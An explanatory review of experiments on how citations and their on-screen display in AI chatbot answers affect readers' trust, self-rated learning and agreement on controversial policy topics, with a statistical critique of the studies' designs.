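# How Citations in AI Answers Affect Learning and Persuasion on Controversial Topics

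## How AI answers cite sources and how their effects are measured

Many chatbots and AI search tools add citations, which are markers or links that point to web pages or documents offered as support for an answer. The page, outlet or author that a citation points to is the cited source. On a controversial topic, where informed people disagree and no single fact settles the matter, a citation could affect a reader in several ways. It could make the answer more convincing no matter which page it points to. It could help the reader check the claims and learn something. Or it could matter little compared with the content of the answer and what the reader already believed. Computer scientists and psychologists have run experiments relevant to all of these possibilities, but they have measured different outcomes, and a rise in one is weak evidence about the others.

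### Where the citations come from

A language model, the kind of AI system behind these products, can write an answer from what it learned in training, without being given any documents. A developer who wants citations has to supply documents either before or after the model writes the answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds sources before the model writes its answer. It turns the user's question into a web search, adds extracts from the resulting pages to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with a marker next to the sentences that draw on each page. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) used a system of this type, Perplexity's sonar-pro, for an experiment on the display of citations.

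In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) generated answers first and added citations afterward. They sent each participant's question to ChatGPT, cut long replies to three sentences, and ran the finished text through a Google search, using the top results as citations. A page found this way may well agree with the answer, but it cannot show where a claim came from, because the claim was written before the search. This matters most when the answer is wrong, since searching for a mistaken sentence can return pages that repeat the mistake or merely use similar words.

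Some systems that add citations after drafting an answer use more sophisticated methods. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that revise the draft based on the evidence they retrieve. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes others that use signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, to trace a sentence back to a document.

When a system searches and when it adds citation markers are also separate choices. It can retrieve pages, draft an answer, and only then match sentences to pages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared markers written along with the text against markers added in a second pass. Two expert annotators found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with second-pass markers, compared with 69% of the others. Most of the methods ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model far behind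 current ones, so the percentages are dated. The comparison still shows that citations added after drafting can support an answer well, though a page that supports a claim may not be where the claim came from.

A citation marker written along with the text is also not a reliable record of where the text came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced which internal components of the same small model control whether it attaches a citation to a factual answer. The model relied heavily on shallow matching, such as whether the answer and the document mention the same person or thing. A reader can therefore infer from a retrieval-first system's citation that the page was probably in the model's input, which she can't infer from a citation added after the fact. But the citation doesn't prove that the sentence came from the page.

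### What the reader sees

The simplest way to display a citation is a numbered marker at the end of a sentence. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants saw the web address only when they moved the mouse over the number. Other systems list the links, either in view at the end of the answer, like a bibliography, or hidden behind a button. Others use source cards, which are small panels showing a source's title, domain and a snippet of its text. Cards can appear in a pop-up over a marker, in a list or in a column beside the answer. A study by He and Liu compared four such arrangements with an answer that had no visible citations.

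Citation visibility is whether source details are on screen without the reader doing anything. A reader who sees only a bare number knows that some source exists, but an open card also lets her see whether it is a government statistics page or a campaign group and judge it accordingly. Visibility is independent of citation count, the number of citations a participant was shown during the task, so an answer can have twenty bare numbers or two open cards.

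### Four outcomes

Dana, a hypothetical reader, asks an AI system whether the US government should provide universal health care, one of the questions in He and Liu's experiment. Before asking, she rates her agreement that it should as 4 on a seven-point scale. The answer argues in favour and includes six citations.

Trust is how accurate, believable or trustworthy Dana rates the answer. She might give it nine out of ten because the figures look right and the cited sources are respectable, and still mark 4 afterwards. Her reservation is about the proper role of government, which the figures don't address.

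Knowledge gain is the increase in what Dana knows about the topic. She might learn that Switzerland covers its residents through private insurers and still hold the same opinion. Researchers can measure this learning with a quiz or by asking her how much she knows before and after. The two results can differ, because a fluent answer can make a person feel well informed even when she can't answer a question about it. He and Liu used self-ratings.

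Agreement change is a shift in how much Dana agrees with a stated claim, whichever side the answer took. Suppose the answer presented both sides evenly, but while reading it Dana thought of her brother's hospital bill and moved from 4 to 5. Her agreement changed even though the answer didn't argue for either side.

Persuasion is narrower. It is a change in Dana's attitude, meaning her evaluation of the issue, that is caused by a message and moves her towards the position the message argues for. The one-sided answer might make her more favourable towards universal coverage even if she recalls none of its arguments and rates it as slick. She would then have been persuaded without gaining knowledge or placing much trust in the answer. Even her mark on the seven-point scale could stay the same, if she now likes universal coverage better but would rather the states provide it than the federal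 government.

*Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) reports that people can learn a message without changing their attitudes, and change their attitudes without learning its content. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students heard a recorded message and then wrote down the arguments they remembered. The number of arguments they recalled had almost no correlation with how much they agreed with the message (0.05 when its arguments were strong and −0.09 when they were weak).

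Comparing a reader's opinion before and after an AI answer can't show by itself that the answer persuaded them, because their opinion might have changed anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to see different versions of an answer. With enough participants, the groups start out similar in politics, age and prior knowledge, so a later difference between them is probably due to the version they saw. Ding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations, but participants chose for themselves whether to check them. A link between checking and low trust could therefore mean that checking lowers trust, or that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check.

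Researchers often express the size of a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around their average. This lets readers compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. If agreement scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and the group with citations ends up 0.8 points higher, the effect is 0.5. Saxena and colleagues follow the usual convention in treating 0.5 as medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average member of the higher group above about 69% of the lower group. Statistical significance is separate from the size of an effect. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than one time in twenty. In a big sample, even a trivial difference can pass that test.

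### When readers weigh arguments and when they lean on cues

Two theories from social psychology, both several decades older than AI answers, could explain why a numbered citation might change a reader's opinion.

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define elaboration as the amount of careful thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. It ranges from none to a full examination of every argument. It depends on her motivation, such as whether the issue affects her, and her ability, such as whether she has the time, quiet and background knowledge to think it through. When both are high, she takes what they call the central route, and her attitude follows her own judgement of the arguments. When either is low, she takes the peripheral route and relies on cues, such as an expert's name, that let her reach a quick verdict without weighing the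 arguments. Cues matter relatively more as scrutiny falls.

Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes formed through careful thought to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than those formed through the other route. Attitude shifts of the same size can therefore have different consequences. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) illustrates this with work on prejudice, in which high and low thought reduced prejudiced attitudes by equal amounts, but the reductions from high thought held up better over time and when challenged. An experiment that measures attitudes only once, minutes after reading, cannot tell from the size of the shift which route produced it.

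Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, independently drew a similar distinction. Systematic processing means working through the arguments. Heuristic processing means applying a simple learned rule, such as "experts can usually be believed". Rules take less effort but are less reliable, so people should use them when the judgement is not very important and turn to the arguments when being right matters. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, later stated this in terms of confidence. A person has an actual and a desired level of confidence in her judgement. She tries to close the gap with rules first, and works through the arguments only if the rules don't make her confident enough and she is able to do so.

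In her own test, Chaiken gave students a message with either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable university administrator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the administrator's likeability, while those who expected to discuss something else did the reverse. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, since anyone can notice that a list is long without reading it. The same objection applies to citation count. If six citations persuade readers more than two, readers could be responding to the additional evidence or to how well sourced the page looks.

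Their 1981 experiment removed the ambiguity by holding the number of arguments at eight and varying their quality. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded case for a compulsory final exam, to begin either the next year or in ten years, when it could not affect them. The recording used either strong or weak arguments, and the students learned that it came from either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. When the exam was ten years away, attributing the case to the commission rather than the class made it more persuasive by about 0.7 standard deviations, averaged over strong and weak arguments. When the exam was a year away, the difference was only about 0.1. Argument quality mattered more for the nearer exam, where strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 for the distant exam.

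Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Averaging the 0.7 and the 0.1 to measure whether an expert source persuades would have hidden it. Studies of citations raise similar questions, for instance whether the effect of a display depends on how many citations it contains.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the two theories differ on whether cues and careful thought can operate together. Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 text describes a continuum and allows for careful thought that leans to one side, though Chaiken and Ledgerwood read it as treating the routes as mutually exclusive. The heuristic-systematic model does spell out how a cue can tilt careful thinking, and this may be its most useful part for contested issues. In one experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood recount, people read a description of a new answering machine, attributed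 to either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart pamphlet. Among those with good reason to think hard, clearly strong or clearly weak arguments could override a source that pointed the other way. When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced what people thought of them, and in turn their attitudes. Arguments about universal health care are usually mixed in this way.

People can also choose rules of thumb that protect a conclusion they want to keep. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a person who trusts experts when they affirm her values, but applies the rule "the other side's sources can't be trusted" when they don't. The same cited source could therefore raise agreement in one reader and lower it in another.

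### Cue, argument or prompt to think

In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the same feature of a message can affect readers in different ways, depending on how much they are thinking. For citations, the model's predictions for readers who think more and those who think less differ most clearly when the sources are weak.

For a reader who is barely thinking, a citation acts as a cue. If Dana sees only citation numbers, a strong source and a weak one look identical and should make the answer equally persuasive, though more numbers may make it more persuasive. If source cards are open, she can also respond to a source's name, so a famous medical journal can persuade her more than an unknown blog. In both cases, the content of the cited page plays no part, and any change in her view should fade fairly quickly.

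A reader who is thinking hard can treat the cited source as part of the argument. Such a reader has reason to accept a figure on the uninsured if the source is a national statistics office, but to doubt the same figure if the source is a lobby group's press release. In the second case, the answer might have been more persuasive without a citation. Petty and Briñol describe the equivalent result for arguments. Adding weak reasons to a message increases persuasion when people merely count the reasons and reduces it when people assess them.

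Between these extremes, a citation can change how much a reader thinks about the answer. Petty and Briñol cite evidence that people read more carefully when they doubt a source's trustworthiness than when they are sure of it. If Dana doubted a cited source, she would then examine the answer's own arguments more closely, and would be more persuaded if they were good and less persuaded if they were poor. If she trusted the source, she would read less carefully, so the quality of the arguments would matter less. The 1981 figures are weak evidence of this pattern. With the exam ten years off, argument quality made a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations when the source was the school class and less than 0.2 when it was the commission, though neither difference was statistically significant.

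The position of the citation may matter too. Petty and Briñol report that naming a credible source after a message makes careful readers more confident in whatever they just thought about it. This makes a strong message more persuasive but a weak one less so, because readers also become more confident in their unfavourable thoughts. A list of sources at the end of an answer comes after the message, whereas readers may see a card beside the text first.

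Applying these theories to AI answers extends them beyond the cases they were based on. In the classic experiments, the source was the person or organization behind the message. In an AI answer, the system writes the message and cites a separate source, so a reader can distrust one and respect the other. An experiment that compares answers with and without citations can show that citations have an effect. To find out which role the citations play, researchers have to vary the quality of both the cited sources and the answer's arguments, and measure attitudes as well as trust.

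## An experiment on citation display, knowledge and agreement

He and Liu asked participants how much they knew about a policy issue, how interested they were in it, and how far they agreed with a statement about it, both before and after they researched the issue with an AI system. The experiment is unusually useful here because many studies of citations measure trust but not learning or persuasion. Displays that keep sources in view lowered self-rated knowledge gain when answers had few citations, but this effect shrank and then reversed as the number of citations grew. One of these displays, a sidebar of source cards, also raised agreement with the statement. Both of these main findings depend on how one reads a regression table, and the obvious reading is probably wrong.

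### The task and the four displays

He and Liu recruited 394 people online in the United States and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each person received one of three policy questions, such as one on universal health care, chatted with the AI system for four turns, and wrote a short essay. The control group saw answers without sources, while the other four groups each saw a different citation display.

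The collapsible list hides sources until the reader clicks to open it. The hover card shows sources only when the mouse rests on a citation marker. The footer lists sources below each answer, visible but possibly far from the sentences they support. The aligned sidebar shows source cards in a column beside the text. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers with the same displays, questions and AI model, describes the sidebar's layout. Each card sits as close as possible to the sentence that cites it without overlapping its neighbours, and a source cited several times stays nearest its first mention.

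The designs vary in how visible the citations are and how easily a reader can get from a sentence to its source. The sidebar is high on both and the collapsible list is low on both. Citations in the footer are visible but awkward to reach, while those in the hover card are less visible but easy to reach.

Commercial products use similar arrangements. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a survey of nine deployed systems including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, found in-text markers in all nine, sidebars in six, footers in five and cards in three. However, a product's sidebar may not line up with the text as He and Liu's did.

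### What participants did with the sources

Participants with the visible displays moved the mouse over sources far more often than the others, but people in every group rarely clicked them. The figures below come from the follow-up, which had 372 participants and no control group, and are averages per person over the whole task.

| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
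| Hovers over citation markers | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Clicks on markers | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Clicks on cards | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Seconds spent reading opened material | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |

The sixfold gap in card hovers between the sidebar and the collapsible list overstates the difference in attention. Adding hovers over markers brings the totals to about 41 for the sidebar and 24 for the list. Some of the extra hovering may be accidental, because a mouse crossing the screen can pass over the sidebar's cards, while the list's cards are hidden until someone opens it. Clicks are also hard to compare, because people with the collapsible list, who clicked most, had to click to see any source details.

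Half the participants in the follow-up took more than 23 minutes over the task, but the average time spent reading opened sources was about a minute at most. The typical participant read for even less time than that. The standard deviations were roughly two to three times as large as the averages, because a few people read a good deal while many read almost nothing. Any effect the displays had on knowledge or agreement therefore came mostly from the titles, domains and snippets on screen, not from the cited pages.

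He and Liu found limited effects on participants' ratings of the system and of their experience with it. *Seeing to Think?* similarly found that the display had no significant effect on trust, perceived transparency or participants' confidence in their essays. The researchers measured trust with three statements, such as whether the participant would trust the chatbot's information enough to put it in an essay. They conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can add friction without losing trust. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because a study with about 93 people per group could easily miss a modest loss of trust.

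### Knowledge, interest and agreement

To analyse the ratings, He and Liu used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other measured variables constant. They allowed the effect of each display to depend on citation count, so each effect has two parts: a starting value and a change per citation. Relative to the control group, the estimates that matter most are these:

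- Sidebar, self-rated knowledge gain: −1.93 + 0.08 × citations
- Footer, self-rated knowledge gain: −1.28 + 0.05 × citations
- Sidebar, agreement change: 1.89 − 0.06 × citations

The sidebar's effect on knowledge gain starts at −1.93 and rises by 0.08 with each citation, reaching zero at about 24 citations. The footer's effect reaches zero at about 26. The sidebar's effect on agreement starts out positive and would reach zero at about 31 citations, but the estimated change of −0.06 per citation isn't statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with an effect that doesn't vary with the number of citations.

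Filling in some numbers shows how much the answer depends on where one looks.

| Citations shown | Sidebar, knowledge gain | Footer, knowledge gain | Sidebar, agreement change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.93 | −1.28 | 1.89 |
| 10 | −1.13 | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| 22 | −0.17 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| 27 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1.27 | 0.72 | −0.51 |

These crossing points are approximate. A published slope of 0.05 could have been anything from 0.045 to 0.055 before rounding, so rounding alone puts the footer's crossing point anywhere from 23 to 28 citations. Sampling error widens the range much further.

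The results for interest don't fit He and Liu's explanation in their abstract, which attributes the initial loss of interest to high-visibility displays. In their table, the starting value for interest is significantly negative for the sidebar, the collapsible list and the hover card, and the last two hide source details. The footer, a high-visibility display, did not have a significant drop. This doesn't prove that the footer differs from the rest, since one estimate can just miss significance while another just reaches it. But high visibility is a poor explanation for a drop that appears in both low-visibility designs.

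### A sidebar with no citations

The starting value, −1.93, is the estimated effect of a sidebar in a chat with no citations, where the sidebar would be an empty column. Researchers usually call this value a "main effect", which wrongly suggests the sidebar's effect on an average participant. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains that when one variable in an interaction keeps its natural zero, the main effect of the other variable is its effect at that zero.

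Researchers often mistake such coefficients for unconditional effects. Clark and Golder (2023) warn against this in *Interaction Models*, and in an earlier survey of political science journals, they and a colleague found the mistake in 63 of 101 articles. Clark and Golder also advise researchers to plot an effect only between the lowest and highest values in the sample, and to show how many observations lie at each point. Readers of He and Liu's paper can't do this, because He and Liu don't report even the average citation count.

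The follow-up partly fills this gap. Its participants saw 26 or 27 citations on average, whichever display they had. They could continue past the four required turns, and about 39% did. At the same rate per turn, a four-turn chat would contain about 22 citations. If the first experiment was similar, its typical participant saw close to the number of citations at which the estimated effects on knowledge gain are zero. Most participants would then fall in the middle rows of the table above, and almost none in the top row.

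The crossings might fall near the average because a fitted regression line passes through the average effect at the average citation count. If a display makes no difference to the average person, its line passes through zero there. Any upward slope then puts the line below zero at lower citation counts, and the apparent harm grows as the count falls. With a slope of 0.08 and an average of 27 citations, the starting value would be about −2.2, and He and Liu estimated −1.93. For the footer, a slope of 0.05 and an average of 26 give −1.3, almost exactly the −1.28 they estimated. The same calculation for the sidebar and agreement gives 1.6, compared with an estimate of 1.89. The large starting values may therefore add very little to what the slopes already show. A display with no average effect on knowledge would produce much the same table if citation count had some link to knowledge gain.

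He and Liu measured knowledge only before and after the task, so the slope compares different people who ended up with different numbers of sources, rather than tracking each person through a conversation. Their statement that visible displays "initially" reduced knowledge gain could therefore also be misread to mean that readers learn less early in the chat and catch up as sources accumulate.

### Variables that arise after assignment

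If most of the information is in the slopes, it matters whether they reflect an effect of citations. He and Liu randomly assigned the display but not the number of citations, which depended on what each participant typed and what the system found. Someone who asks for statistics on waiting times in Canada will probably get more citations than someone who asks for a general opinion, and may also learn more, with or without a sidebar.

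A moderator, the variable on which an effect depends, should not be affected by the treatment. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition. Age and prior interest meet it, but citation count may not, because readers who see a column of sources may ask different questions from readers who see none, and this could change the number of citations they get. He and Liu's model also includes two other variables that arise after assignment, how much readers hovered and how long they spent on the task.

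Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the danger with an imaginary class meant to increase voting. Suppose researchers control for students' interest in politics, measured after the class. They then compare uninterested students who took the class with uninterested students who didn't. If the class worked, the first group contains only students it failed to interest, while the second still includes some it would have interested. The first group may therefore vote less, and the class will seem to have reduced turnout. This kind of bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

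Hovering creates a similar problem here. Imagine that the sidebar has no effect on knowledge. In every group, half the participants are curious and raise their self-rating by two points, and the other half don't raise theirs, so the average gain is one point. In the sidebar group, the curious people hover over thirty cards and the others over none. In the control group, nobody hovers because there is nothing to hover over. If we compare people who hovered equally, we compare the incurious half of the sidebar group, who gained nothing, with the whole control group, who gained one point on average. The sidebar then appears to lower knowledge by one point. A regression with many variables is less crude, but it has the same kind of bias. The bias would be strongest for the footer and the sidebar, which participants hover over most and for which He and Liu report a loss of knowledge.

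The control group raises another problem. Liu and colleagues require both treated and untreated people at a given value of the moderator to estimate an effect there, but nobody in the control group was shown 24 citations. If their citation count is the number of pages the system retrieved but did not display, the comparison at 24 makes sense. If it is zero, the regression has no control participants at 24, and the estimate there mixes the effect of the display with every difference between people who saw few citations and people who saw many.

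In the follow-up, average citation counts hardly differed between displays, which is somewhat reassuring, but the counts were more spread out for some displays than others. The standard deviation was about 13 citations for the collapsible list and 12 for the sidebar, but about 7 for the footer and 8 for the hover card. Participants furthest from the average have the most influence on a regression slope, so a few very long chats could have shaped the results for some displays and not others.

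He and Liu's problem is common. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of the 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 conditioned on variables that the treatment could have affected. To measure the effect of a display, researchers can compare the average change in each group with that in the control group, without adjusting for anything that happened after assignment. They can measure a trait such as prior interest beforehand, although Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that asking early may change how people respond. Citation count doesn't exist until the chat begins, so researchers have to assign it to learn its effect, as Ding and colleagues did.

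### Self-ratings and the side the answers took

Even a perfect comparison would measure how much participants thought they knew. A display that exposes disagreement could lower self-rated knowledge because people learn something from it. Suppose Dana rates her knowledge of health care 5 out of 7, then sees cards from a ministry, an insurer and a think tank whose titles conflict on costs. She may lower her rating to 4 because she has learned that the question is harder than she thought.

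In *Seeing to Think?*, people who rated their own knowledge highly before the task wrote essays that scored slightly lower for critical thinking, after adjustment for education, interest and other variables. This is a reason to doubt that people with higher self-ratings are better informed, although a language model marked the essays and good reasoning isn't the same as knowing facts. He and Liu had no quiz that could test whether they are.

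The agreement result has a different weakness. He and Liu's title includes the word "persuasion", but they don't report which side the answers took. In the follow-up, they instructed the AI system to present several viewpoints fairly on controversial topics and to express no political bias. If the system had similar instructions in the first experiment, most answers probably argued for no particular position, and a change in agreement wouldn't count as persuasion. The change may have come from visible sources that leaned to one side even though the text didn't, or from participants convincing themselves while writing, since they gave their second rating after both the chat and the essay.

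Suppose instead that the answers did take sides, some for the statement and some against. Persuasion would then raise agreement in some participants and lower it in others, so the average change could be zero even if the sidebar made every answer more convincing. Combining three policy questions adds to the problem. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to classify each answer's position and count movement towards it as positive. A chat log makes this feasible, and it would be the most informative reanalysis of these data.

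### What a sample of 394 can detect

The five groups in He and Liu's experiment had about 79 people each. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a comparison of two groups, is √(2/n) standard deviations when each group has n people, or 0.16 for groups of 79. According to Gelman, an experiment has an 80% chance of producing a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. For He and Liu, that is an effect of 0.45 standard deviations (2.8 × 0.16), which is close to a medium effect. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, they would need a standard error of about 0.036, which requires about 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 in all.

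If ratings before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's first rating lowers the detectable difference from 0.45 to about 0.32. He and Liu could also have combined the two visible displays and compared them with the two hidden ones, which would double the size of the groups. Neither step would make an effect of 0.1 detectable, and changing the layout of some links could easily have an effect that small.

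Interactions are even harder to detect. Gelman shows that in a balanced experiment with two equal subgroups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, which he considers a reasonable default, detecting it takes sixteen times as many people. For He and Liu, that would mean about 1,260 per group. Their interaction involves a continuous count, not two subgroups, so the multiple is only a rough guide, but Gelman's conclusion is still relevant to any small experiment. A study with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. A statistically significant slope of 0.08 in a sample of this size is therefore more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

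The number of tests also raises the chance of a false positive. Each of the four displays has a starting value and a slope for each of three outcomes, which makes 24 coefficients, not counting the perception ratings. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 71%. In the follow-up's perception results, three of the 42 coefficients for displays and their interactions with citation count are significant, when chance alone would produce about two.

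The five-page paper appeared under the same title in the proceedings of CHIIR 2026, a conference on how people search for information. In the follow-up, the researchers asked about knowledge, interest and agreement again after the task but did not report the changes. A replication would be the best way to find out which of the estimates are real, but so far there doesn't seem to be one for knowledge gain or agreement change. *How Should Generative AI Cite Sources?* (Liang, Yang and Sun, 2026) is an independent test of citation formats, but the outcome it reports is perceived transparency. A list of sources and markers in the text each increased perceived transparency, and using both added only a limited benefit.

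### How the three views could read the results

He and Liu didn't vary the quality of the sources, so their experiment can't show that good and bad sources would have convinced people equally. The sidebar results are roughly what we would expect if citations acted as a credibility cue whatever their quality. The sidebar was the most conspicuous display and the only one that raised agreement, and participants moved towards the statement although they opened few sources. But the footer also kept sources in view and didn't have the same effect. The estimate for the sidebar also falls as citations increase, whereas readers impressed by the length of a list should agree more as it grows. This fall isn't significant, so it is only mild evidence against the view that citations convince readers whatever their quality.

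Participants felt that they had learned more as the number of visible citations rose, which fits the view that citations help readers check claims and learn. The follow-up found a similar pattern in the essays. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar's estimated effect on critical thinking was −0.36 plus 0.02 per citation, so it turned positive at about 18 citations. Participants with the sidebar often returned to the sources while writing, and the researchers suggest that it acted as an external memory, so participants didn't have to keep track of the evidence in their heads. This is plausible for people writing essays that need citations, as participants did, citing sources about five times each. It may apply less to someone who asks one question and reads the reply. Neither experiment randomly assigned citation count, so more engaged participants could account for the slopes in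 both. Reading times were also short, so checking claims against the cited pages probably explains little of the benefit.

The paper's least noticed results fit the view that content and prior beliefs matter more than citation display. There were few differences in how people rated the system, and the effects on self-rated knowledge are probably close to zero at a normal number of citations. In the follow-up, participants who already agreed with the policy statement trusted the chatbot more, while the display had no detectable effect on trust. But He and Liu didn't vary the content of the answers, so they can't compare the influence of content with that of the display. With 79 people per group, they could also easily have missed an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

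## The view that citations make answers more convincing whatever their quality

Short reading times in the follow-up to He and Liu's experiment suggest that most readers of AI answers do little checking. Readers who never open a link can't tell whether the page supports the sentence, but the citation can still influence them. They have probably learned from school essays, newspapers and encyclopedias that claims with sources are more reliable, and they can apply that rule to an AI answer without reading the sources. On this view, irrelevant citations add as much persuasiveness as good ones, provided that few people open them.

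Experiments with AI answers give fairly good evidence that citations raise trust. The evidence that source quality makes no difference is weaker. To argue that citations change minds, people who hold this view must rely on earlier research on speeches and essays by human authors.

### Naming sources in human messages

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, describes a typical experiment from the 1950s in which Robert Cathcart compared two versions of a speech. Both backed their assertions with evidence, but only one named the person or document quoted and gave the place and date.

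In *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect*, O'Keefe (1998) averaged the effects from experiments like this in a meta-analysis. He included only pairs of messages that gave the same information with and without its sources. Across 13 pairs with 2,106 participants, the average correlation between naming sources and persuasion was 0.073, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.128. This is a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, which means the average person who received the sources was more persuaded than about 56% of those who didn't. The measures of persuasion included opinion change, agreement after the message and intentions to act.

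Naming sources had a larger average effect on credibility, meaning ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and believability. The correlation was 0.169 (confidence interval 0.028 to 0.311), equivalent to a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations. This estimate comes from only four pairs of messages and 553 people.

It wasn't obvious beforehand that naming sources would make an advocate more persuasive. In *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, a journal article on the same research, O'Keefe points out that an advocate who spells out the support for her claims gives the audience more to object to. But the audience may also infer that someone so open about her sources is honest and well informed. A reader could draw the same conclusion about an AI system that lists its sources, even though a system can add links automatically to a finished answer.

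Earlier reviewers found the research on evidence confusing. In *A summary of experimental research on the effects of evidence*, McCroskey (1969) counted nine studies by other researchers. Two found that evidence increased attitude change, two found a trend in that direction, and five found no significant effect. Smith, in *The Effects of Truth and Desirability Evidence*, described the great majority of tests as negative or conflicting. But according to Allen and colleagues (2000), John Reinard reviewed fifty years of this work in 1988 and concluded that evidence was effective.

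Small samples could explain much of the disagreement. O'Keefe's 13 pairs of messages had an average of 162 participants each. If the true correlation is 0.073, an experiment of that size has about a 15% chance of producing a significant result, so a small but real effect would produce roughly two significant results out of nine. The comparison is loose because the studies McCroskey counted didn't all test the naming of sources. Researchers used "evidence" to mean facts, statistics, quotations and their sources, often in combination. Reinard's 1998 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.25 for adding an expert's testimony, but a quotation gives the audience another statement to consider as well as a name.

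Naming sources didn't always help. In ten further pairs of messages, researchers had added sources and changed something else at the same time, such as how fully the message set out its arguments. The average correlation with persuasion was 0.050, and the confidence interval included zero. O'Keefe found no sign that making several improvements had more effect than making one. Even among the 13 simpler pairs, the results varied more than chance would explain.

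Similar variation appears throughout research on persuasive messages. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed meta-analyses of many kinds of message design choices. The average effects were typically correlations of around 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, and these included both positive and negative values. A choice that is more persuasive on average can therefore be less persuasive in a particular case.

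The biggest gap in the human research is the effect of citing poor sources. Most of the experiments named sources that the audience would probably respect, and some researchers tested this in advance. O'Keefe found only two experiments that compared poor sources with no sources. Naming poor sources seemed to reduce persuasion in Luchok and McCroskey's experiment, but in Cronin's, sources with low credibility were more persuasive than none.

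O'Keefe suggests that the first result would occur if people scrutinized sources carefully, and the second if they treated any named source as a sign of merit. The view that citations make answers more convincing whatever their quality holds only if people do the second, and the older research doesn't establish how common that is.

O'Keefe also considered whether sources work by improving the audience's opinion of the speaker. If they do, speakers with low credibility should benefit most, because they have more room to improve. He found no such pattern, although few studies tested it and most of those changed several features at once. Sources may instead make the individual argument more believable without changing what people think of the speaker. In the same way, a reader could remain wary of chatbots but believe a particular sentence because it has a citation.

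Spelling out the reasons for a claim had about twice the persuasive effect of naming sources. O'Keefe (2002) reports an average correlation of about 0.14 across 18 studies of more complete arguments, compared with about 0.07 for source citation. The human research therefore supports a modest benefit from citing respectable sources and a larger one from explaining arguments better.

### Valid and random citations

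Ding and colleagues tested the effect of poor citations by attaching random ones to some AI answers. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated the trustworthiness of each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, the software replaced the real search results with links it had found for other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could come with a link about cooking.

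Answers received an average rating of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. These gains are about 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations, and the difference between one and five citations wasn't significant. In a regression that adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, while making them random lowered it by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that citations increase trust even when they are random. Trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none when calculated by adding the two coefficients, and about 0.25 points higher when calculated from the group averages. The paper doesn't report a test of either difference. The closest test it reports covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers had an average trust rating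 of 7.55, which wasn't significantly different from 7.73 for answers without citations.

However, the lower ratings for random citations are also hard to explain. Participants moved the mouse over a citation number to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. For the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same. If only checked answers could lose trust, they would have to lose about 2.7 points on average to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers.

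Ding and colleagues checked whether seeing an irrelevant address made people more suspicious of later answers and found no such change. Part of the apparent penalty therefore probably comes from chance differences between the groups, which supports the view that citations convince readers whatever their quality. If most participants couldn't tell random citations from valid ones, the overall gain of about 0.4 points may be a better estimate than 0.13 of the effect of a random citation that readers don't check.

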